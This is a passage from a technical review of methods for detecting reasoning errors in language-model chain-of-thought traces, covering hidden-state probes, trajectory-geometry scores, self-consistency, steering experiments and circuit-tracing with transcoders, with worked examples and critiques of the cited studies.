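The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If a probe always gives 0.5, the first term is 0, but the second term adds 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 points more accurate than asking the model directly.

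The main objection is that truth isn't the only feature with a low loss. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether the question mentions boxes. It gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for every question that mentions boxes, and the reverse for all the others. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They also added one of two random words to film reviews and found that the probe could learn to detect which word was added instead of the review's sentiment.

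A probe that does track truth may still label true claims false and false claims true, because swapping all the ones and zeros also gives a loss of zero. Such a probe could score the claim in each step of a trace, but a low training loss wouldn't show that the scores measured correctness. Even a good probe could score 12 × 8 = 98 as true if the model represents it as true.

### Following a trace from step to step

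Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, try to find the first invalid step from the way the hidden state moves. They think of a trace as a path on which correct steps follow a steady course and the first error causes a sudden departure. Their main method, the "teacher", has five stages:

1. It averages the hidden states of the tokens in each step, taken from the last layer, to get one vector per step.
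2. It subtracts the average vector of the correct steps in that trace and divides by their spread.
3. It reduces each vector to 16 numbers with a contrastive projection, which picks out directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps.
4. It computes how far each step lies from the centre, how far the path has moved since the previous step (velocity), how much that movement has changed (acceleration), and whether the path has kept its direction. It also averages the velocity and acceleration terms over three steps.
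5. A small network turns these features into a probability of error. The first step above a threshold is the predicted first error.

For the projection, let μ₀ and C₀ be the mean and covariance of the correct steps, and μ₁ and C₁ those of the first errors. The 16 directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀

A direction gets a high value if first errors lie far from the correct steps or vary a lot along it, and a low value if the correct steps vary a lot along it. Alvarez and Baheri prove that this choice maximizes the gap between the average squared distance from a first error to a correct step and the average squared distance between two correct steps. In practice, they also give later wrong steps a small weight.

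Their theory replaces the features with a single distance. Let φ_t contain the position, movement and change in movement at step t. The score S(t) is the average squared distance from φ_t to the correct transitions. In the simplest case,

S(t) = ‖φ_t − average correct transition‖² + total variance of correct transitions

Suppose the projection leaves just one number per step, the average correct transition is (1, 1, 0), and the total variance is 1. A trace whose first error is at step 4 might look like this:

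| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Movement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Change in movement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −9 |
| S(t) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 69 | 111 |

At step 4, for example, S is (7 − 1)² + (5 − 1)² + (4 − 0)² + 1 = 69. The score is even higher at step 5, where the path turns back towards the correct steps. A rule that picked the step with the highest score would therefore be one step late. Alvarez and Baheri avoid this by taking the first step above the threshold.

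### When a jump reveals the first error

They also prove that this rule works if the first error moves the path far enough. Let μ be the normal level of the score for correct steps and γ the size of the jump at the first error. Put the threshold halfway, at μ + γ/2. If the first error is at step τ, then

P(the rule picks step τ) ≥ 1 − α − β − (τ − 1)q

Here α is the chance that some estimated score up to step τ is off by more than γ/4, β is the chance that the first error's true score is below μ + γ, and q is an upper bound on the chance that a correct step's true score reaches μ + γ/4. If none of these events happens, the first error's estimated score is at least μ + 3γ/4, which is above the threshold, and the estimated scores of all earlier steps are below the threshold.

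With α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the guarantee is 75% for an error at step 11 but only 45% for one at step 41. Each extra correct step adds a chance of a false alarm, so longer traces need larger jumps or steadier correct steps.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes the jump that the method depends on. If the hidden states after an error resemble those of a correct step, no method based on their geometry can reliably find the error, as Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge. They report that 83.9% of first errors lie more than one standard deviation from the correct steps in their projection, but if the correct steps followed a two-dimensional normal distribution, about 61% of them would lie outside that boundary too.

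### A teacher that is given the labels

The teacher can't be used on a new trace because its second stage requires that trace's correctness labels. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge this and present the teacher as a test of whether the hidden states contain a signal at all. But it is a poor test, because centring on the correct steps can create a signal by itself.

If a trace has one correct step followed by an error, the centre is the correct step itself, so that step is at distance zero and every later step is further away, whatever the hidden states contain. With more correct steps, the effect is weaker but doesn't disappear. If all the steps were random points from the same distribution and three were labelled "correct", the average squared distance to the centre would be twice as large for the other steps as for those three. The centre isn't defined for the pens trace, because step 1 is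 wrong and the method treats all later steps as wrong too.

This could also explain why the teacher works about equally well on different models. It located 72% to 78% of first errors regardless of which of three models (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) provided the training and test traces. Alvarez and Baheri take this as evidence of a general geometric signal, but an advantage that comes from the labels would carry over just as well. A control with shuffled labels would show how much of the teacher's performance comes from the centring.

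### How often the method finds the first error

The version that someone could actually use is the "student", a network that reads the raw step vectors of a finished trace in both directions. It learns from step labels and from the teacher's output but doesn't require labels afterwards. This makes it a kind of trained probe, not a coherence measure. These are the percentages of first errors located:

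| Method | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (uses the trace's labels) | 68.7 | 88.4 | 68.7 | 93.2 |
| Student | 34.4 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 96.8 |
| Linear probe | 24.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 89.3 |
| Token entropy | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 68.5 |
| Attention-based score | 43.8 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

PRM800K and ProcessBench contain mathematical solutions with labelled steps, while HaluEval and TruthfulQA mostly test factual claims. The student did very well on three of the four datasets, but on ProcessBench it was 12 points worse than token entropy, which needs no hidden states.

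The student's AUROC on ProcessBench was much higher than entropy's, at 75.0% compared with 57.1%. This is possible because the AUROC counts every step after the first error as wrong. In a faulty trace, giving later steps higher scores would perfectly separate the correct steps from the wrong ones without locating the error. A comparison with a rule that uses only the step number would show how much the student has learned beyond step position.

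The student also transfers poorly to other models. After training on one model, it located 74% to 76% of first errors in that model's traces but only 27% to 35% in traces from the other two. This is unsurprising, because separately trained networks need not use the same coordinates for their hidden states. Its failure on new datasets is more worrying. When Alvarez and Baheri held out PRM800K and trained it on the other three datasets, its accuracy on PRM800K was 9.7%, compared with 92.9% when the training data included PRM800K. With ProcessBench held out, its accuracy on that dataset was 38.7%, slightly higher than after training on ProcessBench itself.

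The teacher's performance also depended on the dataset. Its AUROC on ProcessBench fell from 91.0% to 59.2% when the teacher was trained without that dataset. Subhnil and colleagues also had no success with a distance score for the unrecoverable step.

### Scoring the whole path

Jiang and colleagues also describe reasoning as a path, but their method, TRACED, only judges whether the whole trace is right. It follows the last layer's hidden state from token to token and weights each direction by its effect on the output probabilities. It then projects the path onto eight directions that best separate labelled right traces from labelled wrong ones. For a trace of T tokens, it computes

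displacement = ‖z_T − z₀‖ / T

and the average curvature, which measures how sharply the path turns. Four moves of length 1 in a straight line give a displacement of 1, while four such moves around a square return to the start and give 0. Right traces tended to have higher displacement and lower curvature. TRACED fits a normal distribution to each group and uses these to judge new traces. Its performance levelled off at about 400 labelled examples.

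Displacement and curvature overlap because both depend on the length of the moves. A right-angled turn between two moves of length 1 has a curvature of 1. If both moves have length 2, the displacement doubles and the curvature falls to 0.5. A path made of small moves therefore tends to have both low displacement and high curvature, even if it doesn't turn any more sharply.

Trace length also affects displacement. Jiang and colleagues found that the distance from start to end grew roughly as T^0.82 in right traces and T^0.53 in wrong ones. Displacement is this distance divided by T, so it falls as traces get longer. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens would lower it by about 22% for right traces and 48% for wrong ones. When wrong traces are longer, as they often are, some of the difference in displacement comes from length alone.

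On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, TRACED had an AUROC of 0.806 on GSM8K and 0.749 on MATH, almost the same as a simple probe (0.800 and 0.747). On GPQA, it did better than the probe with this model (0.830 against 0.759) but worse with Qwen3-4B (0.705 against 0.760). Curvature has a value at each token, so it could in principle mark a place in the trace. But TRACED averages these values, so a sharp turn at step 1 counts the same as one at step 4.

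Furuya and Tanimura's score, StALT, doesn't need labelled traces. For each token and layer, it measures how far the hidden state has moved since the previous token. It averages these distances over layers, giving more weight to layers where the state changed more from the layer below, and then averages the results over tokens. Suppose a network has two layers, where the state changed by 1 and 3 from the layer below and moved by 2 and 5 since the previous token. The weights are e¹/(e¹ + e³), or about 0.12, and 0.88, so this token contributes 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 5, or about 4.6.

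Higher scores went with right answers in reasoning models, but counting tokens did about as well:

| AUROC | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM3-3B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, StALT | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500, shorter traces preferred | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| GPQA, StALT | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| GPQA, shorter traces preferred | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

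StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 traces of similar length, so it measures more than length. But when Furuya and Tanimura trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to a set of problems, the model's StALT score fell steadily while its accuracy on those problems rose slightly. A cut-off chosen before such training might therefore flag too many correct answers afterwards.

Before designing the score, they mapped where in a trace the hidden state's movements differed between right and wrong answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, the differences were mostly near the end. Large movements there were associated with right answers, whereas Alvarez and Baheri treat a large departure as a sign of the first error. Both could be true, because one study averages over tokens and the other looks for a jump between steps. But a method can't flag a step just because the hidden state moved a long way.

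## Comparison with probes trained to predict errors

Supervised probes always need training on traces with marked errors, as did some of the hidden-state methods in the previous section, while coherence measures do not. Whether these traces are worth collecting depends on the task, because a probe can detect wrong answers well and still be little help in choosing between answers or locating a faulty step.

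### Detecting wrong answers

The most direct comparison comes from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Yuan, Su and colleagues generated a trace for each of 100 MATH-500 problems and marked the final answers right or wrong. From the hidden state h at a trace's last token, their probe computes

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets w and b. They then compared detectors on 200 other problems, using Qwen2.5-3B:

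| Method | AUROC | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.95 | One pass over the trace |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.82 | Five traces |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 | One question |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.72 | One pass over the trace |
| Log-probability of the trace | 0.68 | None |
| Confidence the model states | 0.67 | One question |

The probe did best by a wide margin, and it needed little data. In cross-validation, 20 training problems worked as well as 100.

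But Qwen2.5-3B was the model on which the probe worked best. On new problems, probes had an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.85 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yuan and colleagues didn't report self-consistency for these models, so the probe's advantage may not extend to them. Five samples give only a rough measure of agreement, so more samples might have narrowed the gap.

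Some of the probe's highest scores may come from detecting truncated traces rather than reasoning errors. In cross-validation, the AUROC was highest (0.98) for Qwen2.5-72B, which got only 33% of the problems right, while the smaller 14B version got 65%. The 72B model probably did worse because Yuan and colleagues limited traces to 512 tokens, which would cut off many longer solutions before the answer. If they counted these as wrong, the probe could score well just by recognising unfinished text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes this problem in his own data. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a model's answers to school problems counted as correct, but with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers he could read were correct.

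A probe may also need new training examples for each subject. When Yuan and colleagues applied their probes trained on mathematics to commonsense science questions, the AUROC was about 0.55 for both models tested. Probes trained on the science questions scored 0.54 and 0.69 on other science questions. Self-consistency doesn't need training examples for a new subject, although its accuracy also varies between subjects.

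### Recognising a hard problem

A probe can detect wrong answers without using any information about the reasoning. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. A detector that flags every hard problem and no easy ones has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it gives every trace of the same problem the same score.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two sources of information with a simple formula. If λ is the share of the AUROC's right–wrong pairs in which both traces are attempts at the same problem, then

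pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

A detector that recognises only the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. With one trace per problem, as in Yuan and colleagues' main test, the pooled AUROC never compares two traces from the same problem, so λ is 0. Even with ten traces for each of 1,000 problems, at most one pair in 1,000 comes from the same problem.

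A predictor of errors can score well using only the difficulty of the problem. Bulut used the success rate of DeepSeek-R1's other attempts at the same problem to predict whether each of 192,000 answers was correct. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.873 without using the reasoning trace.

Yuan and colleagues did check for this. They sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces on problems that had both. The effect size d is the difference between the average scores divided by their standard deviation:

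| Model | Problems with both kinds of trace | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 |

The range given in the text, 0.55 to 0.83, doesn't match the table at either end. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, d was −0.30, meaning wrong traces looked slightly less suspicious than right ones, although with only 14 problems this could easily be chance.

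These effects are much smaller than the headline AUROC suggests. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B therefore seems to detect some information about the individual trace, but much of its 0.95 AUROC probably comes from recognising which problems are hard for the model.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Xi, Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on factual questions, with far more data. They sampled ten traces for each of 1,000 questions from four datasets and trained a probe on the hidden state just before the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the pooled AUROC was 0.91 on one dataset and 0.83 on another, but the within-question AUROC was only 0.65. For Ministral-3-8B, a reasoning model from Mistral, the within-question AUROC was 0.64.

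Recognising hard questions still helps users decide how far to trust an answer. On the training dataset, the probe's estimated probability of being right differed from the actual accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues then trained a model to include the probe's estimates in its answers. On questions from other datasets, this reduced the average difference from 54 to 11 points, and users no longer needed access to the hidden states.

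### Predicting failure from the first step

A probe that works early in a trace could save the compute needed to finish it. On 89 problems, Yuan and colleagues applied the probe to the hidden state after the first step and got an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840). They describe this as 98% of full-trace performance, but the full-trace probe reached only 0.80 on these problems, far below the 0.95 in the main comparison.

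They also trained a classifier on the words of the first step, and it scored 0.59. The model stated almost the same confidence for wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87), so they concluded that the model detects its own errors and conceals them.

The results don't establish this. The word classifier received only the text of the first step, but the hidden state also depends on the problem, so the gap between them may partly reflect the problem's difficulty. The within-problem comparison did not test the first step separately. Counting words is also a crude way to analyze a step, and a better classifier might find more evidence in the same text. Since Yuan and colleagues didn't mark where the errors were, some first steps may already have contained one.

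Bulut's experiments support the first objection. He rebuilt an earlier probe that predicted success from the first four tokens of a trace. Its AUROC was 0.849 on traces pooled across problems, but 0.496, no better than chance, on traces from the same problem.

In a separate test, Bulut examined whether early signals improve on predictions made from the question alone. A baseline that used features of the question, such as its length and official difficulty, had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measures of uncertainty and hidden-state movement over the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so there was no clear benefit, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate one.

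Kirin found early evidence of whether an individual trace would end correctly. He studied a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token, on logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". He used only traces that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens. At that point, his probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. In a test on 73 pairs of traces, each pair with one correct and one incorrect trace of the same problem, the probe gave the correct trace the better score 74% of the time.

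Much of this evidence was also in the text. On Kirin's second set of problems, a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, both across problems and within them. Early prediction within a problem therefore seems possible for some models and tasks, but it doesn't show that the model's internal states contain evidence of an error that is missing from its text.

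### Choosing between answers

Choosing the best of several answers to one problem depends entirely on the comparison within that problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 traces per problem and returned the answer of the trace that the probe found least suspicious:

| Accuracy (%) | Random trace | Probe's choice | Majority vote | At least one trace right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
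| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was better than self-consistency at detecting errors (0.95 versus 0.82) but worse than majority voting at choosing answers (62% versus 75%). Knowing that a problem is hard does not help in choosing between two answers to it.

Suppose 7 of 12 traces of the pens problem give the right answer, 27, and a probe separates them only weakly from the wrong ones, with scores that are better by 0.55 standard deviations on average. If the scores are normally distributed, the best-scoring trace is right about 80% of the time, because a single wrong trace with an unusually good score can be chosen instead. A majority vote is always right. If only 3 traces are right and the other 9 all give 28, the vote is always wrong, but the best-scoring trace is still right about 46% of the time. A probe is therefore most promising where the majority is wrong,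 which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that probes stayed well above chance on self-consistent errors.

This benefit is hard to get without knowing when the majority is wrong. Xi and colleagues found that choosing the trace with the highest probe score gave almost the same accuracy as majority voting. Kirin found that his early probe did not measurably help decide when to withhold an answer once he knew how much several finished samples agreed. Althoubi found no method, including weighting votes by confidence, that significantly beat plain majority voting.

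Choosing between possible next steps has worked slightly better than choosing between whole traces. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a predictor on the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that gather information from earlier tokens. At each point in a trace, the model proposed several next steps, and the method kept the one with the highest

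score = λ × predicted chance that the step is correct + (1 − λ) × average token probability

(Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to Bulut's λ.) These are the average accuracies on five sets of text questions:

| Model | Majority vote | Steps chosen by the model's own evaluation | Steps chosen with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 57.2 | 56.6 | 58.7 |
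| Llama-2-70B | 70.6 | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

The probe gained only 0.6 to 1.5 points over voting, and voting did better on some individual datasets. The probe's gain of 0.9 to 3.2 points over the model's own evaluation is more informative, because those two methods differ only in how they estimate whether a step is correct.

### Using the probe to correct errors

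Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using error detection to improve answers, including choosing among traces and having the model revise its solution. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points for both Qwen2.5-3B and 7B. Using the probe to choose between the original and the revision brought accuracy back to its starting level, and revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by one point.

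They also tried to change the hidden states directly. If w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, their steering formula is

new h = h − α(h · w)w

Setting α = 1 removes the component of h along the probe's direction, and higher values push the state in the opposite direction. The best setting raised accuracy by three points for the 3B model and four for the 7B model, but the strongest push lowered the 3B model's accuracy by six points.

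The fourth experiment used problems with both right and wrong traces, and hidden states from a right trace were copied into a new attempt. For the 3B model, replacing the states cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal mixture of the old and new states cut it to 0%. For the 7B model, replacement left accuracy at 33% and the mixture cut it to 7%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can detect errors but can't be used to correct them. The copying experiment is weak evidence for this. A hidden state also encodes the words so far and the model's place in the calculation, so copying it from another trace changes much more than the error signal. The resulting nonsense shows that the copied states don't fit their new context.

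Steering is a better test because it changes only one direction. It had little effect, but the direction that best predicts errors may not be one the model uses to produce them. In the fourth experiment, subtracting the error direction, rather than copying states, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages could come from as few as 15 attempts, in which case the gain would be two more correct answers.

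Kirin also failed to improve answers by steering, branching from altered states, or giving harder questions more computation. So far, probes have been more useful for deciding what to do with a finished answer than for repairing the computation that produced it.

### Which errors the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues tested probes on a much larger scale, with 144,000 traces from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. Their main detector, the *confidence probe*, is a small transformer that takes the hidden states of one token per step at two layers. It is trained on final answers to predict the chance that a trace will end correctly.

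The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, including sentence length and how often the model checked its work or reversed itself, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe was reliably better, but the researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.05 would not count as evidence that the probe used information in the hidden states. Combining the two still raised the AUROC about 0.04 above the text classifier's. After the researchers removed the part of the probe's score explained by problem difficulty, problem source, trace length and answer format, its AUROC was 0.73 for the 4B model and 0.72 for the 8B model.

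They did not compare the probe with self-consistency, so their study doesn't show which detects errors better. It does show how much a probe's value depends on what it is compared with. Yuan and colleagues' word classifier was easy to beat, but a richer description of the text worked nearly as well as the hidden states.

The probe also missed some kinds of failure more than others. A wrong trace counts as missed if the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being right:

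| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B (%) | Missed, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72 | 80 |
| Trace that became unrecoverable partway | 71 | 81 |
| Near miss | 49 | 47 |

These high figures are partly due to the 50% cut-off. Only 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe gives a chance of success below 50% only when there is strong evidence of an error. With a stricter cut-off, such as 80%, the probe would miss fewer errors but flag more correct answers.

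The 8B probe failed to flag traces that became unrecoverable more often than it failed to flag near misses. The gap was 12.5 percentage points after the researchers controlled for trace length, difficulty, the position of the answer and how recoverable the trace was at the start. For the 4B model, it was only 3.7 points. One plausible reason is that a near miss still shows signs of uncertainty at the end, while a trace that settled firmly on a wrong route looks much like a successful one. The probe would then be weakest on errors that measures of token uncertainty also tend to miss.

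A probe can avoid this weakness while using the same hidden states. A second probe, trained on rollout success rates for wrong traces, ranked traces that became unrecoverable as more suspicious than near misses, the opposite of the confidence probe's ranking. The two probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the change of labels may not be the only cause. The second probe's overall detection AUROC was about 0.03 lower.

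### Finding the unrecoverable step

The confidence probe's score changes little at the step where a trace becomes unrecoverable. For the 8B model, the predicted chance of success at that step was 0.035 lower than at other steps of the same trace. The difference was only 0.005 when the comparison was limited to steps at a similar position, and for the 4B model it was indistinguishable from zero. Looking for a sudden drop in confidence is therefore unlikely to locate the step.

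Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes specifically for this task and compared them with a *length rule*. For a trace with L steps, the rule picks

step = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a fraction fitted on other problems. If f is 0.75, the rule picks step 30 in a 41-step trace and step 15 in a 21-step one, whatever the text contains. This is a strong baseline because traces tend to become unrecoverable late. The median position was 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B one.

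The probe designed most directly for the task, the *pointer probe*, takes in the hidden states of the whole finished trace and gives each step a probability of being the unrecoverable one. It learned from 8,971 traces in which rollouts had identified that step. The scores below are hit rates within two steps:

| Model and test traces | Training target | Probe (%) | Length rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
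| 4B, 2,289 traces | The unrecoverable step (pointer probe) | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| 4B, 818 traces from a second set of rollouts | The unrecoverable step (pointer probe) | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| 4B, 205–242 traces per run | Rollout success rates | 36.4 | 48.1 |
| 4B, same traces | Final answers | 30.4 | 48.1 |
| 8B, 2,805–2,918 traces per run | Rollout success rates | 42.9 | 50.3 |

The researchers trained the pointer probe ten times for the first comparison, and it never beat the length rule. They did not train one for the 8B model, so the result for that model is less complete.

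The one exception was an ensemble that averaged five pointer probes. With one weighting of the training data, it beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0). With another, it led by 1.7 points, but the interval included zero. The individual pointer probes also differed from the rule in which traces they got right. On about a third of the traces, only one of the two methods was right, and these cases were split about evenly between them. Always choosing the correct method on those traces would raise the hit rate to about 64%. Some of the extra hits would be lucky guesses, but the hidden states probably contain some information about the step that length does not.

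An untrained method did worse. It measured how far each step's hidden state was from the hidden states of correct traces of the same problem, assuming that a trace moves away from them when it fails. On 76 traces, its AUROC for the unrecoverable step was close to 0.5 across the layers tested. In larger tests it was 0.55 to 0.56, while a score based only on the step's position reached 0.63 to 0.74. The method also needs correct traces for comparison, so it can't be used on a problem that nobody has solved.

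A search using rollouts located the target step to within two steps in 80.4% of cases, and needed rollouts from only 6.6 points per trace on average. The comparison with the probes favors the search, because it used the same stored rollouts that had defined the target step. A new set of rollouts might have placed that step elsewhere. Even so, rollouts measure recoverability directly instead of inferring it as a probe does.

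### Whether the labels or the probes failed

Subhnil and colleagues point out that noisy labels could have hidden a real signal. Labels based on 8 rollouts agreed with those from a more thorough set 64% of the time, and labels based on 16 rollouts agreed 75% of the time. Their two collections of rollouts also assigned different kinds of failure to 84 of the 815 unrecoverable traces that appear in both. Nobody knows what hit rate a perfect probe could reach with labels this noisy.

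The other weakness is an error in how they stored the hidden states. They meant to take the state at the end of each step, but took it from up to 512 tokens earlier. For about half of the traces, the state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions.

They think that label noise was the bigger problem, because the ensemble found some information beyond trace length. The scoring also supports this view. Every step has at least 400 tokens, so a shift of up to 512 tokens usually moves the labeled position by only about one step, and a guess two steps away still counts as a hit. But the shift varied between traces and could have blurred the patterns that the probes needed to learn. The results therefore show that these probes failed, but they don't rule out that the hidden states contain information about the unrecoverable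 step.

### Why other hidden-state methods have located errors

Alvarez and Baheri's student, the trained network described in the previous section, found 93% of first errors on one dataset. This doesn't contradict Subhnil and colleagues' results, because the two studies set different tasks:

| | Alvarez and Baheri | Subhnil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | First invalid step | Unrecoverable step |
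| Source of labels | Step labels that come with the datasets | Success rates of rollouts |
| Main comparison | Other detectors, such as token entropy | A rule that uses only trace length |

The difference in targets alone could explain a large gap in scores. If the pens trace became unrecoverable at step 4, a method that picked the faulty multiplication in step 1 would count as correct in the first study and wrong in the second.

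A person can label a step such as 12 × 8 = 98 as wrong by checking the arithmetic, whereas labels from rollouts depend on the model and on chance in sampling. A probe may well detect a clear error in the text more easily than a gradual loss of recoverability.

The baselines could also explain the conflict, because Alvarez and Baheri did not test their student model against a rule based on step position. To find out whether the targets or the baselines are responsible, researchers would need to mark both the first invalid step and the unrecoverable step in the same traces and compare every method with the same position rules.

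Chen and colleagues report that their best probes judged individual steps with up to 85% accuracy, but this task was also easier than judging steps in real traces. In the mathematics data, the correct steps came from existing solutions and GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones, so a probe could use differences in style as well as correctness. In a real trace, the same model writes both the right and wrong steps.

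### Incoherent stories

De Langis, Öncel and colleagues tested whether a probe can recognise an inconsistency when it knows where to look. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2026), they used 25 pairs of short stories. Both stories in a pair contain the same key sentence, such as "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries", but in one of them Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. They trained probes on the hidden states of six models and also asked the models whether the stories were coherent:

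| Model | Probe at the key sentence (%) | Probe at the end of the story (%) | Surprise at the key sentence (%) | Model's own judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85 | 67 | 88 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94 | 82 | 88 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80 | 68 | 69 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96 | 82 | 83 | 71 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 8B | 85 | 60 | 85 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 63 | 77 | 74 |

The figures are the share of stories each method classified correctly, and "surprise" means how improbable the words of the key sentence were under the model. The probes at that sentence did better than the models' own judgements in every case. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rated coherent stories 6.63 out of 7 on average and incoherent ones 6.61. But surprise, which doesn't require a trained probe, did as well as the probe or slightly better for two of the six models.

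The researchers supplied the position of the contradiction, so neither the probe nor the surprise measure had to find it. The probes were much less accurate by the end of the story. A model may not carry forward everything it computed earlier, so a probe that uses only the last token of a trace may miss an inconsistency that was detectable several steps before.

De Langis and colleagues then tested whether the probes were detecting contradiction or merely surprise. They used versions of the stories with an explanation that removed the contradiction, for example that a friend who thought Mary was a vegetarian had confused her with someone else. The cheeseburger was still unexpected but no longer inconsistent. Probes separated these stories from the incoherent ones with only 41% to 64% accuracy, where chance is 50%, compared with 80% to 92% for the ordinary pairs.

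With only 25 pairs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop was large for all six models. A probe trained on similar examples could flag a correct but unusual proof step for the same reason, and it could miss an ordinary-looking mistake such as 12 × 8 = 98.

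## Comparison with circuit analysis

A probe can flag step 1 of the pens trace without showing whether the model misread a number, picked the wrong operation or multiplied incorrectly. Coherence measures have the same limitation, because each one reduces a step or a trace to a score. Circuit analysis is an attempt to recover part of the computation as a graph of the internal features that influenced an output. If the attempt succeeds, the graph can help explain an error as well as find it.

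### From a network to a graph

Individual units in a network rarely have one clear meaning, which makes its computation hard to follow. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with *transcoders*. A transcoder replaces the feed-forward part of a layer and is trained to produce nearly the same outputs from the same inputs, but it has many more units, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers call these units features and can often work out what one does from the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might respond to numbers ending in 6, and another might make the word "multiply" more likely.

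An *attribution graph* shows how such features influenced one prediction. Its points are the input tokens, the active features and the likeliest next tokens. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give each arrow between two points a strength:

strength = activation of the source × weight from source to target

A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.0 to its target. If another feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, it subtracts 0.6, so the target receives 0.4 in total. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the most influential parts. This typically removes 90% of the points and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

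Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph carried the rough size of the sum and another carried its last digit. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always the new value.

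The graphs are also incomplete. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a small model with their largest transcoder in place of its feed-forward parts, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. For a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but the graph doesn't explain those terms. The graph also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a model copied the wrong number from the pens problem, the graph might show the copying without explaining why the model attended to that number.

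### Judging a step by its graph

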